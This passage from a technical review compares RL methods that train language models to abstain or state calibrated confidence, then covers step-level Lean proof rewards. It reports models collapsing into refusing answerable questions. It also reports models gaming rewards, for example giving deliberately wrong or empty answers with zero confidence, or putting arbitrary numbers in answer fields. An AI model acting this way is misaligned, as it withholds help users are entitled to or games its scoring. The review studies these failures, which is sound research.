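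A single run with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 also collapsed by update 10, even though this model started more cautious. It initially answered only 51% of the questions it could answer when given the option to abstain. Its median probability of answering easy questions stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 updates, then recovered between updates 6,310 and 7,943. At the end the median was 1.0 but the mean was 0.65, so the model still refused a substantial share of easy questions most of the time. The late recovery fits the theory, but one run is not enough to establish how long a collapse usually lasts or whether larger models generally recover.

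In a smaller experiment, Che and colleagues trained only a gate with four parameters, using the language model's stored answers. When answers were rare, changing the penalty did not change GRPO's update, as the calculation for a group with a single answer predicts. The answer rate at which the penalty stopped having an effect fell by a factor of 3.79 when the group size rose from 64 to 256, close to the predicted factor of 4.

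These experiments show that collapse can happen in a full language model, but Che and colleagues built the training mixture to meet the condition that answering everything loses points. The theorem for full text-generating models also assumes that separate parameters control answers and refusals, which is not true of an ordinary language model. The experiments suggest that the result holds without this assumption, at least when the model must choose whether to answer in its first token. Che and colleagues did not test refusals in free text, models from other families, or reasoning tasks.

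It is uncertain how often real training meets the first condition. When AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark that scores answers at +1, −1 and 0, launched in 2025, only three of more than 36 leading models scored above zero. But a developer chooses the training questions, and an easier mixture would avoid the problem.

### Repairs that keep abstention as an action

Che and colleagues would take abstention out of training. Their model always answers and reports a confidence, and answers below a confidence cut-off are withheld afterwards. Two other methods keep "I don't know" as a response and change how training treats it. Both are meant to improve on TruthRL, which Wei and colleagues published in 2025. TruthRL gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, the same as Reinforced Hesitation at λ = 1. One method replaces this reward, and the other keeps it but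 adjusts the advantages calculated from it.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that this reward could push Meta's Llama-3.1-8B into what they call an abstention trap. With 64 questions per update, the model soon abstained on everything. They trace the problem to groups of responses that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which were the most common groups affecting abstention early in training. Abstentions in these groups always get a positive advantage, so the model learns to abstain more. Once every response is an abstention, the rewards are all equal and learning stops.

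Before training, Llama got 38.7% of these factual questions right and abstained on 6%. Even if it had answered that 6% correctly, its success rate would have been about 45%, below the 50% threshold, so the first of the three conditions held. The trap is therefore a plausible example of the same collapse outside the two-symbol setup, though Gao and colleagues did not test the shared gate or the KL penalty.

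Their method, KARL, makes the reward depend on whether any response in the group is correct.

| Group | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct response | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| No correct response | – | +1 | −1 |

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use an answer-only reward, under which groups containing only wrong answers and abstentions provide no training signal. The other half use the KARL reward, so that the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, every question uses the KARL reward. When Gao and colleagues used only the answer-only reward in the first stage, abstentions disappeared and the second stage could not bring them back, much as reinforcement learning alone failed to teach the Granite model to abstain.

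The table gives their results on NaturalQuestions, the set of factual questions used for training. The last column is the score per 100 questions at a penalty of 1.

| Model | Training reward | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong | Conditional accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Answer-only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 56.3% | +12.6 |
| | TruthRL | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 75.2% | +23.4 |
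| | KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 71.9% | +26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Answer-only | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% | 37.0% | −26.0 |
| | TruthRL | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 70.0% | +6.8 |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% | 52.1% | +2.1 |

KARL recovers much of the lost coverage, but it makes more errors by answering more questions. For Qwen, the TruthRL reward does better at a penalty of 1. Gao and colleagues use a different reliability score, which gives more weight to coverage, and so conclude that KARL has the better trade-off.

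The reward partly explains the additional errors. Suppose seven responses in a group of eight attempt the question and the eighth could either answer or abstain. Answering earns +1 with probability *p*. Abstaining earns +1 only if the other seven all fail, which has probability (1 − *p*)⁷. Otherwise, either choice earns −1, so abstaining is better only when *p* is below about 20%. KARL escapes the trap partly by encouraging guesses that TruthRL's 50% threshold would rule out.

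*TIAR* keeps the TruthRL reward but adjusts the advantage of each abstention. It adds 1 − 2*p̂* to that advantage, where *p̂* is the share of correct answers among the attempts in the group. The adjustment is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all succeed. Its developers, at Pennsylvania State University, first tried putting 1 − 2*p̂* directly into the reward, but this lowered average accuracy by 0.76 percentage points. They attribute the drop to a change in the group mean that weakened the push towards correct answers on hard questions.

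The TruthRL reward already pushes in these directions, so TIAR strengthens that push and keeps the threshold at 50%. In a group with one right answer and seven abstentions, TIAR lowers each abstention's advantage from −0.38 to −1.38, which should help a model stop abstaining too often on questions it can answer. But TIAR also strengthens the push towards abstaining on hard questions, where the collapse begins, and it has no effect when all eight responses abstain.

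The measured benefit is small. The researchers trained on 656 factual questions and tested on AbstentionBench, a collection of tasks that includes many unanswerable questions. TIAR beat the TruthRL reward on 17 of 31 datasets in abstention F1, which penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions. Average accuracy was 72.6% for TIAR and 72.7% for TruthRL. Each result comes from a single training run, so TIAR's lead in F1 could easily be due to chance.

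Neither method has been shown to work for training on formal reasoning. Gao and colleagues trained their models on factual questions but also tested them on reasoning tasks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning problems, the Llama model trained with the TruthRL reward abstained on 28.1% and got 53.4% right. The one trained with KARL abstained on 11.3% and got 62.5% right, and the untrained model got 64.3% right. Excessive caution learned on factual questions can therefore carry over to reasoning, and KARL reduced that effect.

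### Do the conditions hold for the puzzle runs?

The puzzle runs offer a rough check of the theory on formal reasoning. The model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained without a penalty answered almost every puzzle, so its scores approximate those from always answering. It averaged +0.837 with no penalty for errors and −2.36 with a penalty of 20, which implies that about 16% of its responses were wrong. The scores at other penalties can be calculated from these figures.

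| λ | Mean score for answering everything | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.68 | Selective abstention |
| 2 | +0.52 | Selective abstention |
| 5 | +0.04 | Selective abstention |
| 10 | −0.76 | Near-total abstention, then recovery on easy puzzles |
| 20 | −2.36 | Total abstention |

Abstention took over only in the two runs where answering everything is estimated to lose points. This agrees with the first condition, but the estimate uses the ability of a fully trained model. At the start of training, nearly half of all responses ran past the token limit and lost 0.5λ, so answering everything almost certainly lost points at penalties of 2 and 5 as well. Those runs probably avoided collapse because the model improved quickly enough at finishing its responses and solving the puzzles. The theory of Che and colleagues allows for ability to improve before the gate closes, but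 nobody has measured how fast each happens on the puzzles.

The model could choose to abstain in these runs, as the theory requires, but it could make that choice after thousands of tokens of reasoning. By then it had far more evidence about its chances than a model that must decide in the first token. The same network handles all the puzzles, so some shared influence on abstention is likely, but it is unknown whether they share anything like a bounded readout. The λ = 10 model went back to answering easy puzzles while still abstaining on over 95% of hard ones, so whatever controlled its abstention could separate the two kinds well.

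Mohamadi and colleagues also switched off the KL penalty, so their runs cannot show whether its effect weakens, although the theory predicts that collapse can happen without it. Because they used Dr. GRPO, erasure of the wrong-answer penalty cannot explain the total abstention at λ = 20.

Only one of the two runs recovered, perhaps because its model never stopped attempting answers entirely. At its low point, the λ = 10 model still attempted an answer in about 3% of its responses to easy puzzles. If those attempts were spread evenly, about one in five groups of eight contained at least one, or some 37 groups in each update. A right answer in such a group would push the model back towards answering. At λ = 20 the attempts disappeared, and a group of eight identical abstentions doesn't push the model in either direction. A much longer run at λ = 20 might still have recovered, though, since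 the puzzle training lasted only 312 updates and the 7-billion-parameter model took more than 6,000 to recover.

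## Scoring the confidence a model states

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models that always answer and state a confidence. Their scheme, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), scores both the answer and the stated confidence. This work came before Che and colleagues proposed removing abstention from training.

### The reward for an honest number

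In RLCR, the model gives an answer and then a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Let *c* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The first term is the ordinary answer-only reward. The second subtracts the Brier score, a measure of forecasting error that the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950.

A right answer therefore earns 2*q* − *q*², and a wrong one earns −*q*². If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

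*p*(2*q* − *q*²) − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The term (*q* − *p*)² is 0 when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the model's expected score is highest when it states its true chance of being right. That score is *p*², which grows with *p*, so choosing the answer most likely to be right raises it further.

Suppose *p* is 0.6.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
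|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

Claiming certainty earns the model 0.16 points less than stating its confidence honestly. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance of being right would lose more, because that answer earns only 0.09 even with an honest confidence. A confidence of 0 always earns nothing, just as "I don't know" does under an error penalty. But any answer with some chance of being right earns more than that if the model states its confidence honestly, so the model never gains by giving up under this reward.

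### Why the score must be bounded

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the stated confidence *q* equals the true probability that the answer is right. The logarithmic score, which gives ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, is also proper. But a proper scoring rule rewards honest confidence only for a given answer, and a model can choose its answers. It can therefore get the best possible score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it.

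With the Brier term alone, a model that states its true probability of being correct, *p*, receives an average reward of −*p*(1 − *p*). This is −0.24 when *p* is 0.6, but the model can get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this reward, its accuracy fell to zero and its calibration was perfect, because it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0.

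With the Brier score, adding 1 point for a correct answer removes the incentive to answer wrongly on purpose, since the expected reward for an honest answer becomes *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². The same bonus is not enough for the logarithmic score. An honest answer with *p* = 0.3 earns 0.30 − 0.61, or −0.31, on average, while a deliberate error with a confidence of 0 still earns 0. Deliberate errors earn more than honest attempts whenever *p* is below about 0.65.

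A larger bonus would shrink this range but not remove it. When *p* is close to 0, the correctness of a slightly better answer is also slightly harder to predict. As *p* rises, the expected logarithmic score falls at a rate of ln((1 − *p*)/*p*). This rate grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so it eventually exceeds any fixed bonus. The corresponding rate for the Brier score is 1 − 2*p*, which never exceeds 1.

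Damani and colleagues used a guessing game to demonstrate the problem. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer almost every time and got nothing right, while the one trained with the Brier score was right 34.4% of the time. On a more realistic question-answering task, the logarithmic version was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version (59.5% against 62.1%). An unbounded score therefore makes deliberate errors possible, but a model may not learn to make them.

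Che and colleagues note that a bonus of exactly 1 is only just sufficient. The incentive to improve accuracy is then proportional to 2*p*, which vanishes at *p* = 0, so a model that always fails and reports zero confidence has no immediate incentive to improve. They recommend a bonus above 1 and use 2 in their experiments.

### Results in mathematics and on factual questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers and on 20,000 factual questions from HotpotQA, which require combining information from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. The model reasoned about the problem, answered, discussed what might be wrong, and then stated its confidence. They used GRPO without dividing by the standard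 deviation.

They compared this with answer-only training, after which they prompted the model for its confidence. The calibration error, given here in percentage points, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers sorted by stated confidence. The last two rows are averages of the results for individual tests.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy, answer-only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, answer-only | Calibration error, RLCR |
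|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics (3 tests) | 72.9% | 72.7% | 26 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Other subjects (5 tests) | 52.5% | 50.9% | 49 | 25 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 37 | 3 |
| HotpotQA | Other factual, science and common-sense questions (4 tests) | 51.2% | 51.4% | 49 | 22 |
| HotpotQA | Mathematics (2 tests) | 59.4% | 65.9% | 41 | 20 |

RLCR improved calibration on the material used for training, with almost no loss of accuracy. It roughly halved the calibration error on unfamiliar material, but the remaining average gap of 20 to 25 points is large. The HotpotQA model was more accurate outside its training domain than the answer-only model, and nearly all of that advantage came from the two mathematics tests.

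RLCR did worse on some individual tests, which the averages don't show. On GSM8K, the set of school-level problems, RLCR's mathematics model had a calibration error of 12 points, compared with 5 for answer-only training. On a common-sense test, its HotpotQA model had an error of 30 points, compared with 9. Both tests are easy, with around 90% of answers right, so the answer-only model is well calibrated on them even though it states high confidence almost everywhere. RLCR's model got 91% of the common-sense questions right, so its error there came mostly from underconfidence.

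Damani and colleagues also measured the probability that a right answer receives higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50% if confidence were assigned at random. On mathematics, the answer-only model scored 47% and RLCR scored 67%. A separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, trained to predict whether the answer-only model was right, scored 78% and had the same calibration error as RLCR. The classifier was therefore the better choice for a developer willing to run two models on familiar mathematics problems.

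The written discussions of uncertainty in mathematics were often generic and did not refer to particular steps. Damani and colleagues tried to improve them by first training the model on 500 analyses written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This raised the separation score to 78% and lowered the calibration error to 8 points, but it also reduced accuracy on other subjects to 43.8%, mainly because the model had learned to put arbitrary numbers in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt to warn against this brought accuracy back to 49.8%.

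Most of the improvement in calibration seems to come from the reward rather than from asking the model to discuss its doubts. On HotpotQA, prompting the answer-only model to do this reduced its calibration error only from 37 to 34 points, while the RLCR model's error was 9 points even when it skipped the discussion. With the newer Qwen3-8B, however, RLCR reduced the error on HotpotQA only from 36 to 23 points, a far smaller gain than with Qwen2.5.

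Damani and colleagues also checked whether the model's confidences were consistent with each other. If a model gives several different answers to one question and only one can be right, its confidences in them should add up to no more than 1. On HotpotQA the totals were close to 1. On unfamiliar tests they often exceeded 1, but by less than they did after answer-only training.

### From stated confidence to abstention

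A developer can use the stated confidence to decide when the model abstains, by withholding every answer whose confidence is below the answer threshold λ/(1+λ). An answer with 60% confidence would be shown at a penalty of λ = 1, where the threshold is 50%, but withheld at λ = 2, where it is 67%. The developer can therefore change the penalty without retraining the model.

The RLCR reward has a close connection to these thresholds. Suppose that at a threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong one earns −*t* and an abstention earns 0. These are the rewards of an error penalty λ = *t*/(1 − *t*), multiplied by 1 − *t*. A model that states a confidence *q* answers at every threshold up to *q* and abstains at every higher one. Adding up its score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

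*cq* − *q*²/2

which is exactly half the RLCR reward. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, prove this identity. RLCR thus trains a model for every threshold at once and gives them all equal weight, whereas Reinforced Hesitation trains it for one.

### Penalties compared with stated confidence

Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether training for a single threshold helps. They trained an RLCR-style version of Qwen3.5-4B on MATH, applied the answer threshold for each penalty, and compared it with the models trained separately at those penalties. The last column gives the separately trained model's lead in points per 100 problems, scored at that penalty.

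| λ | Threshold | RLCR correct | RLCR withheld | RLCR wrong | Lead of the penalty-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.7% | 0.0% | 11.3% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 87.3% | 5.3% | 7.4% | +1.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 80.9% | 13.2% | 5.8% | +4.4 |
| 5 | 83% | 80.9% | 13.3% | 5.8% | +4.0 |
| 10 | 91% | 42.7% | 54.7% | 2.6% | +18.6 |

The two methods tie when errors carry no penalty, and training with direct penalties does better at every other setting. At a penalty of 10, the two make almost the same number of errors, but the penalty-trained model correctly answers about 20 more problems out of every 100.

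Part of the lead comes from poor calibration near the thresholds. Raising the threshold from 83% to 91% withholds another 41 responses per 100, of which about 38 (92%) were right. This is slightly above the 91% needed to justify answering, so the model had understated its chances of being right. At a penalty of 10, keeping the 83% threshold would have reduced the lead from 18.6 points to about 12. At a penalty of 2, keeping the 50% threshold would have reduced it from 4.4 points to about 1. A developer could recover some of this loss by choosing the thresholds on a separate set of problems.

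Mohamadi and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods would make identical decisions if the answers were the same and the confidences were perfectly calibrated. They attribute the difference to limited capacity and imperfect training, because RLCR has to learn an accurate number for every problem while a penalty requires only one decision. The identity for the RLCR reward fits this explanation, since thresholds above 91% make up 9% of the range that RLCR trains for.

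The comparison favours penalties in one respect, because it sets one RLCR model against five penalty-trained models, each with a checkpoint chosen on the test problems to suit its own penalty. It also covers only MATH, so it excludes the puzzles, where abstention was total at λ = 20.

Experiments by Che and colleagues suggest the opposite. They trained models to answer every question and report a confidence, using the same mixture of easy and hard factual questions that had made their penalty-trained models stop answering. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, coverage of the easy questions at the deployment threshold rose from 47% to 78–81% across three runs. Accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.27 to 0.22. One run with the 7-billion-parameter version ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

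The two tests differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

- **Training questions.** Che and colleagues chose a mixture on which answering everything loses points, a condition for collapse. In the MATH runs, answering everything would have lost points only at a penalty of 10.
- **Timing of the decision.** The penalty-trained models in the factual experiment had to answer or refuse in their first token. The MATH models could work through the problem first.
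- **Source of the confidence.** Che and colleagues read the confidence from the model's internal state with a simple trained probe, before the model answered. They did not test a confidence written out in words or digits, which is what the RLCR model on MATH produced.
- **Reward.** They also gave correctness twice the weight it has in RLCR.

The results are therefore compatible. Che and colleagues show that training a model's stated confidence can work where an error penalty fails completely, but they do not compare it with a penalty-trained model that has learned to abstain selectively. The MATH results show that such a model can outperform stated confidence when the penalty for errors is high and known in advance.

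In their own comparison on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues found a calibration error of 31 points for abstention training and 3 for RLCR. They told the abstention-trained model never to abstain and asked it to state its confidence, which its training reward had never scored. The result shows that learning when to abstain doesn't teach a model to state accurate confidences, but we can learn little from it about how well the model abstains.

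### One model that follows a stated target

Earlier attempts to make one model follow a penalty in its prompt had mostly failed. He and colleagues report success with RLEC (Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Confidence Targets). The user states a target *t*, such as 0.9, and the model answers only if it is at least that confident. The rewards are

| Correct | "I am not sure" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
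| (1 − *t*)^*b* | 0 | −*t*(1 − *t*)^(*b* − 1) |

An answer then has an expected reward of (1 − *t*)^(*b* − 1) × (*p* − *t*), which is positive exactly when *p* is above *t*. The exponent *b* scales the rewards but doesn't change this condition. At a target of 0.9, *b* = 0 gives +1 for a correct answer and −9 for a wrong one, and *b* = 1 gives +0.1 and −0.9.

He et al. start training with *b* at 0 and raise it steadily to 1. In their experiments, keeping it at 0 taught the model to distinguish targets early but made its abstention rate swing sharply, while keeping it at 1 left the model unable to distinguish them. The schedule's benefit is less clear in the final results, where fixed values of 0 and 0.5 gave slightly better overall scores but slightly lower accuracy when the model had to answer everything.

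They also drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because most groups contain only one or two different rewards and the division would cancel the target's effect. When they restored the division, the model behaved almost identically at every target.

This cannot be the whole reason for the earlier failures, because Mohamadi and colleagues also left out the division when they trained one model on MATH with varying penalties. Training length may be another reason. Their run lasted 150 updates, while the RLEC runs lasted nearly 600 and the targets in those runs began to separate only around the middle.

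He and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models, with 4 and 30 billion parameters, on equal numbers of mathematics problems and HotpotQA questions. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the smaller model's average abstention rate over eight tests increased from about 19% to 49%. Its conditional accuracy rose from about 68% to 81%, which was nine percentage points short of the 0.9 target.

The next table compares the larger models. At a confidence target *t*, a correct answer scores 1 − *t*, a wrong answer scores −*t* and an abstention scores 0. Scores are per 100 questions, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9, so a model that answered every question correctly would score 55. For RLCR, He and colleagues withheld answers whose stated confidence was below the target.

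| Subject | Test | Answer-only | RLCR | RLEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 50.4 | 50.0 | 50.4 |
| | MATH | 32.9 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| | AIME | −16.9 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| Factual questions | HotpotQA | 22.2 | 21.8 | 25.8 |
| | AA-Omniscience | −19.8 | −17.3 | −1.5 |
| | SimpleQA | −30.9 | −31.1 | −13.2 |
| Science | MMLU-Pro | 30.0 | 35.5 | 33.6 |
| | GPQA | 2.6 | 12.3 | 11.2 |

RLEC scores higher than RLCR when all questions are pooled (26.1 versus 23.6), but its advantage comes from the factual questions. In mathematics the two methods score within a point of each other, and on AIME both do far better than answer-only training. With the 4-billion-parameter model, RLCR has the higher pooled score (23.5 versus 21.4). Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

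The near tie in mathematics is consistent with the large lead that Mohamadi and colleagues found for direct penalties, because the two studies use different scales. The scale used by He and colleagues reduces all rewards when the target is high. On that scale, the 18.6-point lead in the Mohamadi study at a penalty of 10 would be 1.7 points.

RLEC offered finer control than RLCR in these tests. The RLCR model stated confidences only in steps of 0.1, so moving the threshold from 0.81 to 0.89 would have changed nothing. He and colleagues gave RLEC targets in steps of 0.01 on AIME problems, with 1,024 responses to each problem at each target. Abstention rose fairly smoothly, even between 0.90 and 0.95, beyond the range used in training. As the target increased, wrong answers disappeared much faster than right ones. They did not compare RLEC's scores with those of models trained separately for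 each target, so it is unknown whether a single RLEC model can match them.

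## Rewarding each step that Lean accepts

Error penalties and confidence scores both evaluate a response by whether its final answer is right. Lean checks the whole proof, but its error messages also show where a proof went wrong. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) turned these messages into a step-level reward, so that a model could also learn from where a proof failed.

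Judging the steps with Lean adds almost no computation, because training with a whole-proof reward already runs Lean on every attempt. *Local Look-Ahead Guidance via Verifier-in-the-Loop for Automated Theorem Proving* (2025) describes an earlier design that also used Lean's feedback at each step.

### Turning an error log into marks

Lean first runs the tactics in a proof and reports any that fail. *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) lists typical reports, such as a type mismatch (an expression of the wrong kind), an unknown name or a goal left unproved. The finished proof is accepted only if it then passes a check by Lean's kernel, a small program.

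Tactics can contain other tactics, so Lean records a proof as a tree. Kim and Yun flatten the tree into a list ordered by where each tactic starts in the text, which is also the order in which the model wrote them. Each tactic then gets a mark.

| Lean's verdict on the proof | Tactic | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Every tactic | 1 |
| Rejected | Before the first error | −0.05 |
| Rejected | The first error and everything after it | −0.1 |

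In the faulty version of the earlier proof of *q*, `apply hpq` would get −0.05 and `exact hpq` would get −0.1. A whole-proof reward would give both steps the same value.

Kim and Yun count every tactic after the first error as failed, even if Lean reports no error in it. They reason that a language model writes from left to right, so everything after a faulty tactic builds on an invalid beginning. This rule can be too harsh when a proof splits into independent parts, because valid work on the second part still gets −0.1 after an error in the first.

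A valid tactic in a failed proof still receives a penalty, but a smaller one than a faulty tactic. This prevents a model from earning points by filling a failed proof with harmless tactics, which is one danger of step-level rewards.

Kim and Yun describe their marks as an approximation of ideal marks, which would track the probability that the proof so far ends in success. In their simplified model, this probability rises with each valid tactic, because fewer chances for error remain, and drops to 0 at the first error. If each tactic in a five-tactic proof had an 80% chance of being valid, the probability would be 33% at the start, 51% after two valid tactics and 0 if the third is invalid. They do not claim that training on their marks will always favour the same behaviour as training on a whole-proof reward. Their model also treats every valid tactic as progress, which is often untrue.

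### The combined advantage

GRPO normally gives every token in a response the same advantage. Kim and Yun keep that part and add a second one at the first token of each tactic:

advantage = (verdict − mean verdict) / standard deviation + (mark − mean verdict)

The verdict is the reward for the whole proof, either 1 or 0, so the term before the plus sign is GRPO's usual advantage. Within a tactic, every token after the first gets only that term.

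The first token receives the extra credit because it normally belongs to the tactic's name, such as `intro`, `apply` or `have`, and the name largely determines how the proof continues. However, the mistake may be in a later token. In `exact hpq`, the mistake was choosing the assumption `hpq`, but the extra penalty falls on `exact`, which was the right tactic.

Suppose a proof has five tactics and fails at the third. Kim and Yun sampled four attempts per theorem. If exactly one of the other three attempts succeeded, the mean verdict is 0.25 and the first part of the advantage is −0.58, as for each wrong answer in the first GRPO example. The second part is −0.05 − 0.25 = −0.30 for a valid tactic and −0.1 − 0.25 = −0.35 for a failed one. The last column of the table shows what happens if all four attempts failed.

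| Part of the failed proof | Mark | Advantage if one attempt of four succeeded | Advantage if all four failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of tactics 1 and 2 | −0.05 | −0.88 | −0.05 |
| First token of tactic 3 (the error) | −0.1 | −0.93 | −0.10 |
| First token of tactics 4 and 5 | −0.1 | −0.93 | −0.10 |
| All other tokens | none | −0.58 | 0 |

In the successful proof, the first token of each tactic gets 1.73 + 0.75, or +2.48, and the other tokens get +1.73.

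When one attempt succeeds, the faulty tactic gets a penalty only 6% larger than the valid ones. The marks matter more when every attempt fails, because a whole-proof reward then gives the model nothing to learn from, while the marks push it away from the failed tactics twice as hard as from the valid ones. This is common on hard theorems. If a model proves a theorem once in ten attempts, about 66% of its groups of four attempts contain no success.

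Subtracting the mean verdict adjusts for difficulty, so a failure is penalized more on a theorem that the model usually proves. If three of the four attempts had succeeded, the second part would have been −0.80 for the valid tactics and −0.85 for the failed ones.

### The gain over whole-proof training

Kim and Yun trained two 7-billion-parameter models, STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Both write Lean code directly, without reasoning in words first. DeepSeek-Prover produced poor proofs at first, so they trained it on 500,000 examples from the collection that STP-Lean's developers had built. They then used 10,000 theorems from the same collection for reinforcement learning.

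They tested the models on competition problems from MiniF2F and undergraduate textbook problems from ProofNet. Each model made 32 or 64 attempts per theorem, and a theorem counts as proved if Lean accepts at least one attempt. In the table, "start" is the model before reinforcement learning, and the figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Start | Whole-proof reward | With tactic marks added | Gain over start | Gain over whole-proof reward |
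|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 32 | 55.9% ± 0.2 | 55.7% ± 1.0 | 57.1% ± 0.8 | +1.2 | +1.4 |
| | | 64 | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 57.9% ± 0.5 | 59.2% ± 0.5 | +2.5 | +1.3 |
| | ProofNet | 32 | 17.2% ± 0.0 | 17.4% ± 0.6 | 18.6% ± 0.3 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| | | 64 | 19.1% ± 0.4 | 19.0% ± 0.3 | 19.0% ± 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 32 | 54.9% ± 0.7 | 55.3% ± 0.4 | 56.3% ± 0.6 | +1.4 | +1.0 |
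| | | 64 | 57.2% ± 0.2 | 57.4% ± 0.4 | 57.8% ± 0.4 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| | ProofNet | 32 | 16.8% ± 0.3 | 16.8% ± 0.8 | 17.6% ± 0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| | | 64 | 17.7% ± 0.0 | 17.6% ± 0.8 | 18.5% ± 0.3 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

The gain over the starting model combines the effect of the marks with the effect of reinforcement learning in general. The largest figure, +2.5 points, is measured against the starting model, and training with a whole-proof reward alone accounts for 1.2 of those points. Comparing against whole-proof training isolates the effect of the marks. On average over the eight settings, whole-proof training gained 0.2 points over the starting model, and adding the marks gained another 0.9.

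The marks helped in seven of the eight settings and made no difference in the other, STP-Lean on ProofNet with 64 attempts. But the gains are small. On ProofNet's 186 test theorems, a gain of 1.2 points is about two more theorems. In no setting does the gain over whole-proof training reach twice the combined standard deviation of the two results. The settings are also not independent, because the same trained model supplies four of them. Kim and Yun do not say whether the standard deviations cover repeated training runs or only repeated tests of one trained model. The results suggest a small real benefit but don't establish its size.

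These models are also weak compared with more recent provers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 2025 model of the same size that reasons in words before writing its proof, solves about 76% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts per problem. Kim and Yun leave open how to reward the steps of such long reasoning.

### Which parts of the scheme matter

Kim and Yun retrained STP-Lean with parts of the scheme removed or changed.

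| Training | MiniF2F, 32 | MiniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-proof reward only | 55.7% ± 1.0 | 57.9% ± 0.5 | 17.4% ± 0.6 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| Full scheme | 57.1% ± 0.8 | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 18.6% ± 0.3 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| No first-error rule | 56.4% ± 0.9 | 58.2% ± 0.7 | 17.4% ± 0.3 | 18.3% ± 0.3 |
| Mark applied to every token of the tactic | 56.3% ± 0.6 | 57.8% ± 0.7 | 18.1% ± 0.8 | 18.1% ± 0.8 |
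| Mark applied to the last token | 56.7% ± 0.9 | 57.5% ± 0.6 | 17.2% ± 0.0 | 17.7% ± 0.5 |
| Mean verdict not subtracted from the mark | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 57.4% ± 0.7 | 17.9% ± 0.3 | 18.3% ± 0.5 |
| Same mark (−0.1) for all tactics in a failed proof | 57.7% ± 0.2 | 58.7% ± 0.8 | 17.6% ± 0.6 | 18.1% ± 0.6 |

The full scheme scores highest in most columns, which supports the first-error rule and the choice of the first token, though most of the differences are again within about one or two points. Kim and Yun scored all the variants on the same test problems they used for the main results. If they also used those scores to choose their final design, its lead is somewhat inflated.

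The last row is the most informative because it gives every tactic in a failed proof the same mark, regardless of where the proof went wrong. The reward then only repeats Lean's verdict on the whole proof at the start of each tactic. On MiniF2F, this variant gained about as much over whole-proof training as the full scheme did. So the improvement there may come mainly from putting more weight on the choice of tactic, or from pushing the model away from its attempts when all of them fail, rather than from information about which step failed. On ProofNet, the full scheme beat the variant by about one point, or two theorems. The evidence that Lean's step-by-step judgements help is therefore weaker than the main results suggest.

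Training STP-Lean on the marks alone, without the whole-proof part of the advantage, also worked less well. With 64 attempts, the model proved 56.8% of MiniF2F, about the same as before training, and 17.9% of ProofNet, slightly less than before. For DeepSeek-Prover, training on the marks alone matched the full scheme on MiniF2F with 64 attempts, at 57.8%, but brought no gain on ProofNet.

The time limit for checking a proof also affected the results. Kim and Yun stopped Lean after 15 seconds and gave any proof that timed out 0 for the verdict and for every tactic. Taken literally, this rewards a timeout slightly more than a rejected proof, where even a valid tactic gets −0.05. A limit of 5 seconds gave the worst results because too few proofs finished in time. Limits of 10 or 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30, perhaps because they favoured shorter proofs.

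### Valid steps that lead nowhere

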